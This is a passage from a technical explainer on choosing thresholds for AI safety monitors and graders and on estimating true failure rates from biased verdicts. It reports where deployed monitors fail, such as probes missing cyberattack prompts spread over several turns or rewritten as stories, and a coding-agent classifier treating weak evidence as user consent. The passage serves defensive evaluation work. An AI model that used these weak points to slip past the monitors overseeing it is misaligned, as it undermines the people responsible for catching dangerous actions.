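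| Rule | False alarm rate | Bad sessions flagged | False alarms per day | Precision | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise J | 5.3% | 95 | 5,257 | 1.8% | 5,800 |
| Minimise expected cost | 0.99% | 82 | 988 | 7.6% | 2,800 |
| Fix the false alarm rate at 0.1% | 0.1% | 56 | 100 | 36% | 4,500 |
| Fit a budget of 200 reviews | 0.14% | 60 | 140 | 30% | 4,100 |

The number of flags ranges from about 160 to 5,400, although the monitor and its traffic are the same in every row. With equal error costs and equal numbers of bad and sound sessions, maximising J and minimising cost would give the same threshold. They give different thresholds here because J weights the two error rates equally, while there are 999 sound sessions for every bad one.

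*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* explains that maximising J minimises expected cost only if the cost of a miss, divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm, equals one minus the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, a miss must be 99 times as costly as a false alarm, and at 0.1% it must be 999 times as costly. The same threshold also implies different relative costs in populations with different base rates, even if the team's real costs have not changed.

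For comparing models, where no one has to review each flag, Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold that maximises J, chosen on labelled data separate from the data used to evaluate the grader. But even for comparing models, this threshold can be a poor choice when failures are rare. If two models have the same false alarm rate, then by the signal-to-noise ratio used earlier, detecting a small difference between them would take about 11 times as many outputs at the J threshold in the table as at the budget threshold.

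A weighted version of J can take costs into account. The version in *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* amounts to maximising:

catch rate − R × false alarm rate

where R is the cost of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a catch, multiplied by (1 − base rate)/base rate. In the example, R is about 10.

Google DeepMind uses a weight of the same size. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) detect requests for help with cyberattacks using activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state as it processes a prompt. When choosing a threshold, they weight the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because attacks are rare. This weight would imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, and about 1,000 times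 as bad if one in 10,000 were.

Their selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A threshold that gives an acceptable miss rate on one kind of attack can therefore give a much higher one on another.

The threshold with the lowest cost in the table is lenient, with a miss rate of 18% and a false alarm rate of 1%. When flaws are rare, a good threshold will often be lenient unless misses are extremely harmful. Leniency in an AI grader is a problem when nobody chose it, or when the grader's verdicts are used for a purpose where misses matter more.

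### Review budgets

A team that can read only a fixed number of flags can work backwards from that number:

highest false alarm rate = (reviews − bad sessions flagged) / number of sound sessions

Catching 60% of the 100 bad sessions uses 60 of the 200 reviews and leaves 140 for false alarms. With 99,900 sound sessions, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.14%.

If the monitor raises more flags than the review budget covers, most of the bad sessions it catches can go unread. With a 1% false alarm rate and the same catch rate, it would raise about 1,060 flags. Reviewers who read 200 of them at random would find only about 11 of the 100 bad sessions. They would find more by reading the 200 with the highest scores, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

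Reading the top 200 every day needs no estimate of the base rate, but it can hide a change in that rate. Suppose an attack raises the number of bad sessions from 100 to 1,000. The team would notice if it used a fixed threshold, because flags would jump from 200 to about 740, but a fixed number of flags would keep the queue at 200. A team can get the benefits of both by keeping a fixed threshold, counting the flags, and reading those with the highest scores first.

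Setting the threshold to fit the review budget also doesn't show whether the budget is large enough. In the example, moving from the budget threshold to the one that minimizes weighted errors would require about 870 more reviews a day and catch 22 more bad sessions. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, those catches would justify up to 2,200 more false alarms but add only about 850, so hiring more reviewers would be worthwhile.

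#### Reviewers' attention

Reviewers can also miss a flaw that is in front of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

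Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Trained reviewers reading a queue in which 30% of the flags are real would probably be more alert than the testers. Still, if they recognised only half of the 60 bad sessions in that queue, the system would catch 30% instead of 60%. A team can measure how many bad sessions its reviewers recognise by planting known flaws among the flags.

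### Cheap screens and stronger checks

Running a strong model on every session is expensive, so many developers use a cheap screen first and send only the suspicious sessions to a stronger check. If a session counts as flagged only when both of them flag it, then:

overall catch rate = screen's catch rate × check's catch rate on the flawed outputs it receives

overall false alarm rate = screen's false alarm rate × check's false alarm rate on the sound outputs it receives

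Each stage adds misses and removes false alarms. A minority veto has the opposite effect, because only a few graders need to reject an output for it to be rejected.

The monitor in the table could serve as the screen, with its threshold set to maximise J. It would pass on about 5,350 sessions, 95 of them bad, which raises the base rate from 0.1% to 1.8%. If a stronger check then caught 80% of those 95, it could wrongly flag up to 2.4% of the sound sessions it received and stay within the budget of 200 reviews. Together, the two stages would catch 76 of the 100 bad sessions, compared with 60 for the monitor alone. No second check could raise the total above 95, because the screen misses the other five.

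A low threshold suits the screen because its false alarms only use extra computation and do not inconvenience users, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) notes. The check needs its own threshold because the cases that reach it have a higher base rate of real problems, and the sound cases among them are the harder ones that the screen could not clear.

#### Figures from deployed systems

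Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for both stages of a deployed classifier that decides whether a coding agent may act without asking the user. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again in the second stage, this time reasoning before it decides.

| Stage | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
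|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Screen and check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The check removes about 95% of the screen's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the real dangerous actions the screen caught. The overall miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, because the test included only 52 real dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence as the user's consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

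A false alarm rate of 0.4% per action could still interrupt long tasks. If errors were independent, an agent that took 100 actions requiring a check would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic made these errors less disruptive by telling the agent why it was blocked, so that it can usually find another way. The system asks a person to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Under the cost rule, making false alarms less disruptive justifies a lower threshold.

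Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have an even lower false alarm rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe screened all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 and passed about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. The miss rate on live traffic is unknown, but people paid to break the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

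This system combines the scores of the probe and the stronger classifier with nearly equal weights, rather than letting the classifier overrule the probe. This helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues instead set two thresholds on the probe's score. They accept prompts below the lower threshold, flag those above the upper one, and send the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. OpenAI's screening for biological misuse also has two stages. According to *Exstill* (2026), a fast classifier first identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether users may see the response.

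### Coarse and uncalibrated scores

All of these methods need a score fine enough for the chosen threshold. Many graders return only a yes or no, or a whole number from 1 to 10. If 1% of sound sessions receive the highest score, no threshold can give a false alarm rate of 0.14%, because the team must flag all of those sessions or none. If the model's probabilities are available, the team can use the probability of the word "yes" as a finer score.

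A fine-grained score may still be uncalibrated. When a score is calibrated, 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are flawed, for example. The odds formula assumes calibration, so applying it to an uncalibrated score gives a precise but wrong probability.

In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) show that a model can rank scenes correctly and still be poorly calibrated. They asked small open models whether the scene in a photograph made a user's request unsafe. When the request was for camera settings to photograph moving trains, Qwen3.5-2B gave an unsafe probability of 8.5% with the photographer above a rail yard and 26.9% with the photographer standing on the track. The order is right, but a 50% threshold would classify both scenes as safe.

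The model gave the dangerous scene the higher score in 88% of 600 pairs of scenes, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. The best single threshold would have raised its accuracy from 69.8% to 79.0%. The gain from a better threshold ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 percentage points depending on the wording of the prompt, so a team should set the threshold again whenever it changes the prompt.

### Conformal thresholds

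A conformal threshold is set from the ranking of scores in a calibration set so that a chosen error rate stays below a target. The calibration cases and the new cases must come from the same source, but the scores don't need to be calibrated or normally distributed.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use this method to limit false alarms. Given n sound calibration cases, they choose the most sensitive threshold for which:

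(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 999 sound cases and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold may produce up to nine false alarms in the calibration set. The calculation adds one to that count because the next case might also be a false alarm, which would make ten in 1,000.

This formula keeps the false alarm rate below the target on average across possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a rate above it. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that meets the target with a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. It gives a higher threshold and usually needs more data.

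Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of sound cases needed for the stricter guarantee. If a team sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent sound cases, the chance that the false alarm rate exceeds the target is at most (1 − target)^n. To bring that chance down to 5%, the team needs 59 cases for a 5% target and about 2,100 for the 0.14% target in the budget example. The guarantee that holds only on average needs at least 19 cases for the 5% target and 714 for the 0.14% target.

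In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, both versions kept false alarms within their targets on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed errors. With a false alarm target of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong mathematical solutions when it used scores from a model trained to check each step, but only about half when it used the solving model's own confidence.

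Gao found an even larger gap between a good ranking and a useful threshold. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, one probe for hijacked agents caught none of the 38 test cases with a successful attack, even though its AUROC was 0.922. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10%, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. The method's assumption failed because the calibration cases did not represent the test cases well enough.

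#### Counting false alarms per session

A guarantee on the false alarm rate must also hold for the unit that reviewers handle, such as a whole session. If a monitor checks a problem-free session ten times, with a 5% false alarm rate per check, it will flag the session 40% of the time if its errors are independent and 5% of the time if they always occur together. Gao therefore recommends setting the threshold using the highest score from each session. Schirmer and colleagues similarly count a response as one false alarm, however many of its steps trigger the monitor.

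### Unfamiliar traffic

A threshold can fail when an agent starts using new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, the small neural network did even worse than the logistic regression. Its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The network's training data had included no unknown tools, so its response to one was essentially arbitrary. When the researchers randomly hid some tool names during training, the false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

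Thresholds also failed for a detector that had no such gap in its training. It read the text of each step, and its false alarm rate was 0.1% on familiar kinds of work. On three unfamiliar kinds, such as medical tasks, that rate rose to between 5% and 11%. On the other two unfamiliar kinds, banking and email, its catch rate fell to 35% and 62%. A team could not have known in advance whether the threshold would cause too many false alarms or miss too many cases.

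One remedy is to reset the threshold using recent unlabelled traffic. Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 runs, choosing a threshold that kept the share of runs flagged the same as before. For the logistic regression, this cut the average false alarm rate on unfamiliar work from at least 50% to between 22% and 31%. For the neural network, the catch rate fell to between 12% and 27% at an attack rate of 2%. Resetting the threshold cannot restore a detector's ability to tell attacks from ordinary work, even if it brings the number of flags back within the limit.

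When flaws are very rare, a sample of recent traffic is still an easy way to check for false alarms, since nearly all of it is sound. *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly set thresholds that flagged 0.1% of public ChatGPT conversations. The share flagged includes any correct flags, so it slightly overstates the false alarm rate.

### Thresholds from a batch average

Another method that needs no labels is to score a batch of outputs together and flag those that score above the batch's average. It works reasonably well if about half of the batch is flawed. Barrios and Barrios applied this threshold to the averaged scores of two small models and got 83% accuracy on one nearly balanced benchmark.

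The method fails when the base rate changes, because it flags roughly half of any batch whose scores are spread evenly around their average. If every scene in the batch is dangerous, about half score below the average and pass, and if every scene is safe, about half would still be flagged. A service with 100,000 sessions a day could get tens of thousands of flags on a day with no bad sessions.

Barrios and Barrios compared this with a conformal threshold designed to miss 10% of dangerous scenes. For example, a team with 99 flawed calibration cases would set such a threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new flawed case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. Sound cases are not used in the calculation, so the base rate does not affect that chance.

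| Benchmark | Batch average: misses, mixed batch | Batch average: misses, all dangerous | Conformal: misses | Conformal: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 18% | 51% | 10% | 35% |
| MSSBench embodied | 33% | 37% | 11% | 80% |
| VSCBench | 23% | 50% | 10% | 53% |
| ASIMOV | 29% | 48% | 9% | 55% |
| MOSSBench and SIUO | 41% | 48% | 10% | 78% |

The conformal threshold kept the miss rate close to 10% on all five benchmarks, but it wrongly flagged between 35% and 80% of the safe scenes. These models separate dangerous scenes from safe ones too poorly for any threshold to keep both error rates low. That many false alarms would be unworkable for most services, so their teams would have to accept more misses or find a better monitor.

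Limiting misses in this way also requires calibrating on flawed outputs like those that occur in deployment. At a base rate of 0.1%, a team would have to label about 99,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 99 flawed ones.

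## Can the true failure rate be recovered from biased verdicts?

If a team knows its grader's catch rate and false alarm rate, it can calculate the true failure rate from the share of outputs the grader flags, even when the grader is very lenient. In practice the team has only estimates of the two rates, and with a weak grader a small error in either can make the result badly wrong. If people can label a random sample of the same outputs, methods that use that sample are usually safer.

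### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The earlier formula for the share of outputs that a grader accepts has a counterpart for the share it flags:

flagged rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

Since J is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, the right-hand side equals the false alarm rate plus the base rate times J. Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / J

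Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. AI researchers now use it too. For example, *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it to correct its grader's verdicts.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the grader has a catch rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 4%, and it flags 5.575% of them. The correction gives (0.05575 − 0.04)/(0.25 − 0.04) = 7.5%, the true rate.

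Now suppose the team believes the false alarm rate is 5%. J becomes 0.20, and the corrected failure rate falls to 2.9%. With an assumed false alarm rate of 3% it would be 11.7%, and with 6% it would be negative. To measure the false alarm rate to within one percentage point, the team would need about 1,500 labelled sound outputs. A mistake about the catch rate changes the result less. With the correct false alarm rate, assuming a catch rate of 30% instead of 25% still gives 6.1%.

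The error in the corrected rate is exactly:

[(1 − base rate) × (true − assumed false alarm rate) + base rate × (true − assumed catch rate)] / assumed J

In the example, sound outputs outnumber flawed ones twelve to one, so an error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate matters twelve times as much as the same error in the catch rate.

#### Which way the raw score errs

Lee and colleagues give a general formula for the base rate at which the bias in raw verdicts, described earlier, changes direction. The flagged rate is too high below that point and too low above it:

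false alarm rate / (false alarm rate + miss rate)

The example grader's crossover is 5.1%, so it understates a failure rate of 7.5%. But at a base rate of 2%, it would flag 4.4% of outputs, more than twice the true rate.

When failures are very rare, even an excellent grader overstates how often they occur. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. They calculate that at a base rate of 0.1%, a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable content would report nearly double the true rate.

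#### Impossible and empty results

The correction gives a negative failure rate whenever the flagged rate is below the assumed false alarm rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the grader's error rates on a film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

Some researchers replace negative corrected rates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so whenever GPT-5.4 labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, because 3.2% is the model's measured false alarm rate. But that figure comes from 3 errors in 94 pairs, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate of about 1% to 9%. A corrected rate of zero is therefore best read as "too small to measure".

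A lenient grader may also flag nothing, as happened on one data set in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. The study argues that a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true failure rate without human data. That is right if nobody knows the catch rate. But a team that knew the catch rate was at least 20% could conclude from zero flags in 1,000 outputs, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1.5%. A low but nonzero flagged rate is hard to interpret too. The study calculates that with a catch rate of around 20%, flags on 10% of outputs could mean a true failure rate of anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the false alarm rate.

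### The width of the interval

The corrected rate combines three estimates, and each adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, which in the terms used here is:

[flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) / outputs graded
+ (1 − base rate)² × false alarm rate × (1 − false alarm rate) / sound outputs labelled
+ base rate² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / flawed outputs labelled] / J²

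A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also add the equivalent of one extra success and one extra failure to each set of labels, which makes the interval more reliable when the sets are small. In their simulations, this interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while an interval calculated from the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

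Suppose the team with the example grader labels 100 sound and 100 flawed outputs. The table shows how wide the interval would be if only one of the three estimates were uncertain.

| Source of uncertainty | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Flagged rate, from 1,000 outputs | ±6.8 |
| False alarm rate, from 100 sound outputs | ±16.9 |
| Catch rate, from 100 flawed outputs | ±3.0 |
| All three together | ±18.5 |

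The estimate of 7.5% could therefore be anything from zero to 26%. Grading more outputs would shrink only the first margin.

Labels on sound outputs are worth more here, so an even split wastes some of them. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, to get rough error rates, and then dividing the rest so that:

sound labels / flawed labels ≈ (accepted share / flagged share) × √(false alarm rate / miss rate)

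In the example, the rule gives about 159 sound and 41 flawed outputs, which reduces the margin from ±18.5 to ±15.8. The rule assumes that both error rates are small, and this grader misses 75% of flaws, but the exact optimum of 170 sound and 30 flawed outputs reduces the margin only slightly more.

People who can label 200 outputs could instead ignore the grader, choose the 200 at random and count the flawed ones, which would give a margin of about ±3.7 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats this, assuming unlimited verdicts from the grader and a large set of labels. If the grader's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 6% at a base rate of 7.5%, and below about 1% at a base rate of 1%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini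 was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Calibrating on different outputs

The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the calibration set can have a different base rate from the outputs under test. A team can measure the error rates on a set in which half the outputs are flawed and apply them to a stream in which flaws are rare. Lee and colleagues varied the share of sound outputs in a simulated calibration set from 25% to 75% while keeping it at 50% in the test set, and the correction stayed unbiased.

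The condition is that the catch rate and the false alarm rate are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break it. Error rates can vary greatly across agents' runs. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three graders on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs with expert labels. The graders wrongly rejected 12% to 16% of the successful runs in the shortest third and 52% to 82% of those in the longest third. When the analysis corrected each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents, the estimated success rates were off by up to 18.6 points.

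Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents that produced different kinds of runs. They gave the correction the grader's exact average error rates, so the only problem was that these averages didn't match the grader's error rates on each agent's runs. The largest bias was 24.5 points, and the correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

One remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of run, but this takes many labels. When runs were divided into 48 kinds by length, task type and tool use, 4,800 labels still left about a fifth of the runs in groups with too few labels, and the estimates were off by an average of 7.7 points. Having people check a random 12% of the runs under test reduced this error to about 2 points.

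### Comparing two models

A team comparing two models can use fewer labels by calibrating the grader on one model's outputs and applying the same error rates to the other. The false alarm rate then cancels out, and the estimated difference in failure rates is the difference in flagged rates divided by J, the grader's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. But if the grader's error rates differ between the models, dividing by J also magnifies any spurious difference this creates in the flagged rates. With a J of 0.21, a spurious difference of one percentage point becomes nearly five.

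*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison between models. The test used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and judged whether it led to the right answer. They did not see the models' final answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table gives the estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals.

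| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts pointed to the wrong model. The correction with shared error rates made the error about two to three times as large, and its intervals excluded the true value by a wide margin. Most of the error came from false alarms. Mistral Large rejected 1.2% of Qwen's correct answers but 25.4% of Gemma 3's. By the error formula above, applying Qwen's rates to Gemma 3 would overstate its failure rate by about 46 percentage points.

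Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to use because Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09. PPI++, from the family of methods described next, gave the correct direction but overstated the lead.

Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model before sharing a calibration set. That would have given ample warning in biology, where J differed by about 0.3 between the models, but it would not have been enough in mathematics. The two models were practically tied there, and J was moderate and did not differ statistically significantly between them. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

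These results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' guarantee, which holds only if the error rates are stable. But they show that a team needs evidence of stability for each pair of models, and collecting that evidence requires much of the labelling that sharing was supposed to save.

Separate correction can also leave a comparison undecided. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), this correction reduced an apparent difference between two test conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, close to the 7.0 points from the study's primary rater, itself a language model. But the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

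### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating the grader's error rates. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the team adds the grader's average error on that sample to its average verdict on everything else:

failure rate = flagged share of all outputs + (flawed share − flagged share of the labelled sample)

If the grader flags 5.6% of all outputs, and in a sample of 200 it flags 11 (5.5%) while people find 15 flawed (7.5%), the estimated failure rate is 5.6% + (7.5% − 5.5%), or 7.6%. This method doesn't divide by J, so the estimate doesn't become unstable when the grader is poor and J is close to zero.

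A poor grader can still add noise. A refinement called PPI++ gives its verdicts a weight:

failure rate = flawed share of the sample + weight × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. PPI++ uses the weight that minimises the variance. For the example grader, that weight is about 0.28.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with a large random sample, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. They also prove that no standard method beats PPI++ for yes/no verdicts. Their variance formulas give the following margins for 200 random labels, a base rate of 7.5% and an unlimited supply of verdicts.

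| Method | Catch rate 25%, false alarm rate 4% | Catch rate 90%, false alarm rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±14.7 points | ±2.5 points |
| PPI | ±4.2 | ±2.2 |
| Human labels alone | ±3.7 | ±3.7 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 | ±2.1 |

With the example grader, PPI does slightly worse than human labels alone, and PPI++ barely better. The share of labels that PPI++ can save is the squared correlation between verdict and truth:

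J² × base rate × (1 − base rate) / [flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate)]

This is 6% for the example grader and 68% for the better one. So a million verdicts from the example grader are worth about as much as 12 more human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using graders with J between 0.14 and 0.46 and about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals roughly 25 points wide, so with graders this weak, none of the methods narrowed the interval.

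PPI requires labels from the outputs under test, or at least from outputs with the same average grading error. If the team took its labels from a balanced benchmark instead, people would find 50% of the benchmark outputs flawed and the example grader would flag 14.5%. PPI would then add the 35.5-point difference to the flagged rate of 5.6% and report a failure rate of 41%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 7.5% if the grader's error rates were the same on the benchmark.

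Ameur and colleagues use a relative of PPI that lets people check some outputs more often than others, as long as the team records each output's chance of being checked. The method predicts a failure probability for every output and uses the human verdicts to correct those predictions. It divides each correction by the output's chance of being checked, so if people check 1 in 10 outputs of some kind, each correction counts for ten outputs. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

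They also warn against checking the interval after every label and stopping when it looks decisive. In their simulation, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after each run contained the true value at every look only 53.5% of the time. Intervals designed for repeated looks did so 99.5% of the time, but they were wider.

### Regression over many graders

Jain and colleagues tried to reuse human labels across many models. Fourteen graders judged feedback from fourteen models, which gives 196 acceptance rates. Applying the earlier acceptance formula to each rate gives 196 equations in 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback for each model and two error rates for each grader. A regression finds the values that best fit the acceptance rates, with penalties for departing from what human labels have established, the heaviest being on the catch rate.

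The method needs human labels, even though there are far more equations than unknowns. If every model's valid share were five points lower and every grader correspondingly more lenient, the acceptance rates could be exactly the same. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With one model's feedback labelled, the regression matched the best voting rule, and with five models' feedback labelled, its largest error was 1.2 points.

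That last figure is less impressive than it looks. Only six models had human labels, so calibrating on five left one for testing, and the "maximum" is an average over six single tests. It is not comparable to the 2.8 points that Jain and colleagues report for the minority veto, which is the worst error among six models. The models were also similar, with valid shares between 92.8% and 95.4% for five of the six. Without any grader, guessing that each model's valid share matched the average of the other five would have been off by about 2.3 points on average.

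The regression also assumes that each grader's error rates are the same for every model. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it failed in Fiedler's biology test. Using many graders does not remove the problem if they all miss one model's mistakes more often than other models' mistakes.

### Maximum likelihood with bounded error rates

Another approach, maximum likelihood, estimates the failure rate, the catch rate and the false alarm rate together by choosing the values that make all the labels and verdicts most probable. It is as precise as PPI++ when there is plenty of data, but its estimates of the error rates can be implausible when there are few labels.

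Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the drift by confining each error rate to a range. They start by treating all values as equally likely, then use the labelled outputs to calculate a range with a 75% probability of containing the true value. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 of 100 sound outputs, for instance, the false alarm rate would have to lie between about 1% and 5%. The range narrows as labels accumulate.

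The bounds lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which makes a typical error at most about 5% smaller. Sorting outputs by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Both gains were largest when labels were scarce.

However, the estimate is biased if the true error rates lie outside the bounds. For the simpler case where the error rates are fixed at assumed values, Shen and colleagues prove that an error in the false alarm rate matters (1 − base rate)/base rate times as much as an equal error in the catch rate. At a base rate of 1%, this factor is 99. Their proof does not cover bounds calculated from the same labels as the estimate, though these worked well in their experiments.

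### Choosing a method

PPI++ is the best default when people can label a random sample of the outputs under test, separately for each model. The bounded method may do a little better with a few dozen or a few hundred labels, especially if the grader reports its confidence. Rogan–Gladen is suitable when new labels are unavailable but an older calibration set exists, J is high, and there is good reason to think the error rates have not changed. The regression makes sense only for a team that already runs many graders on many models and has labelled all the outputs from several of those models.

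Some teams only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a limit on the flagged rate, which equals the false alarm rate plus J times the original limit. For the example grader, a 5% limit on failures becomes a 5.05% limit on flags, and a 10% limit becomes 6.1%. Because doubling the failure limit raises the flag limit by only about one percentage point, a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can change the test's result.

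Correction is not always worthwhile. Pinterest normally reports its uncorrected rate and applies Rogan–Gladen only when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labelling error is nearly as large as the smallest change the team wants to detect. Dobi and colleagues measure the error rates on a random subsample of the same traffic. They distrust any sudden rise until experts have reviewed the outputs that contributed most to it.

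### Failures rarer than the uncertainty in false alarms

All these methods work poorly when failures are very rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the better grader from the PPI table, with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, would flag 2.09% of outputs. Only about 0.09 percentage points of that would come from real flaws. If the team measured the false alarm rate on 1,000 sound outputs, the margin of error would be about ±0.9 points, ten times the contribution from real flaws. Estimating the failure rate to within half its value with Rogan–Gladen would require about 390,000 labelled sound outputs.

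PPI++ does not have to estimate the false alarm rate, but it gains almost nothing from the grader at a base rate of 0.1%. The grader can reduce the number of labels needed by 68% at a base rate of 7.5%, by 27% at 1%, and by only 4% at 0.1%, because nearly all the flags are then false alarms. Reaching the same precision at 0.1% would take about 15,000 random labels with or without the grader, and a random sample of 500 would usually contain no flawed outputs. Tighter bounds on the error rates do not help either, unless the team knows the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

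Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2020, when a study in Santa Clara County, California, tested 3,330 people for antibodies to the virus that causes Covid-19. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. The test had given 2 false positives on 401 known negative samples, a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.8%. All fifty positives could therefore have been false. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concludes that the data alone could not rule out a prevalence of zero, and *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) gives an interval of 0.09% to 3.51%. The test had a J of about 0.8, far higher than most graders of open-ended work have.

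## How are missed failures counted when failures are rare?

Reviewers usually read only the outputs that a monitor flags. They soon learn the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but they learn nothing about the flawed outputs it missed. A catch rate calculated from the reviewed cases alone would always be 100%, because the monitor caught every flaw among them.

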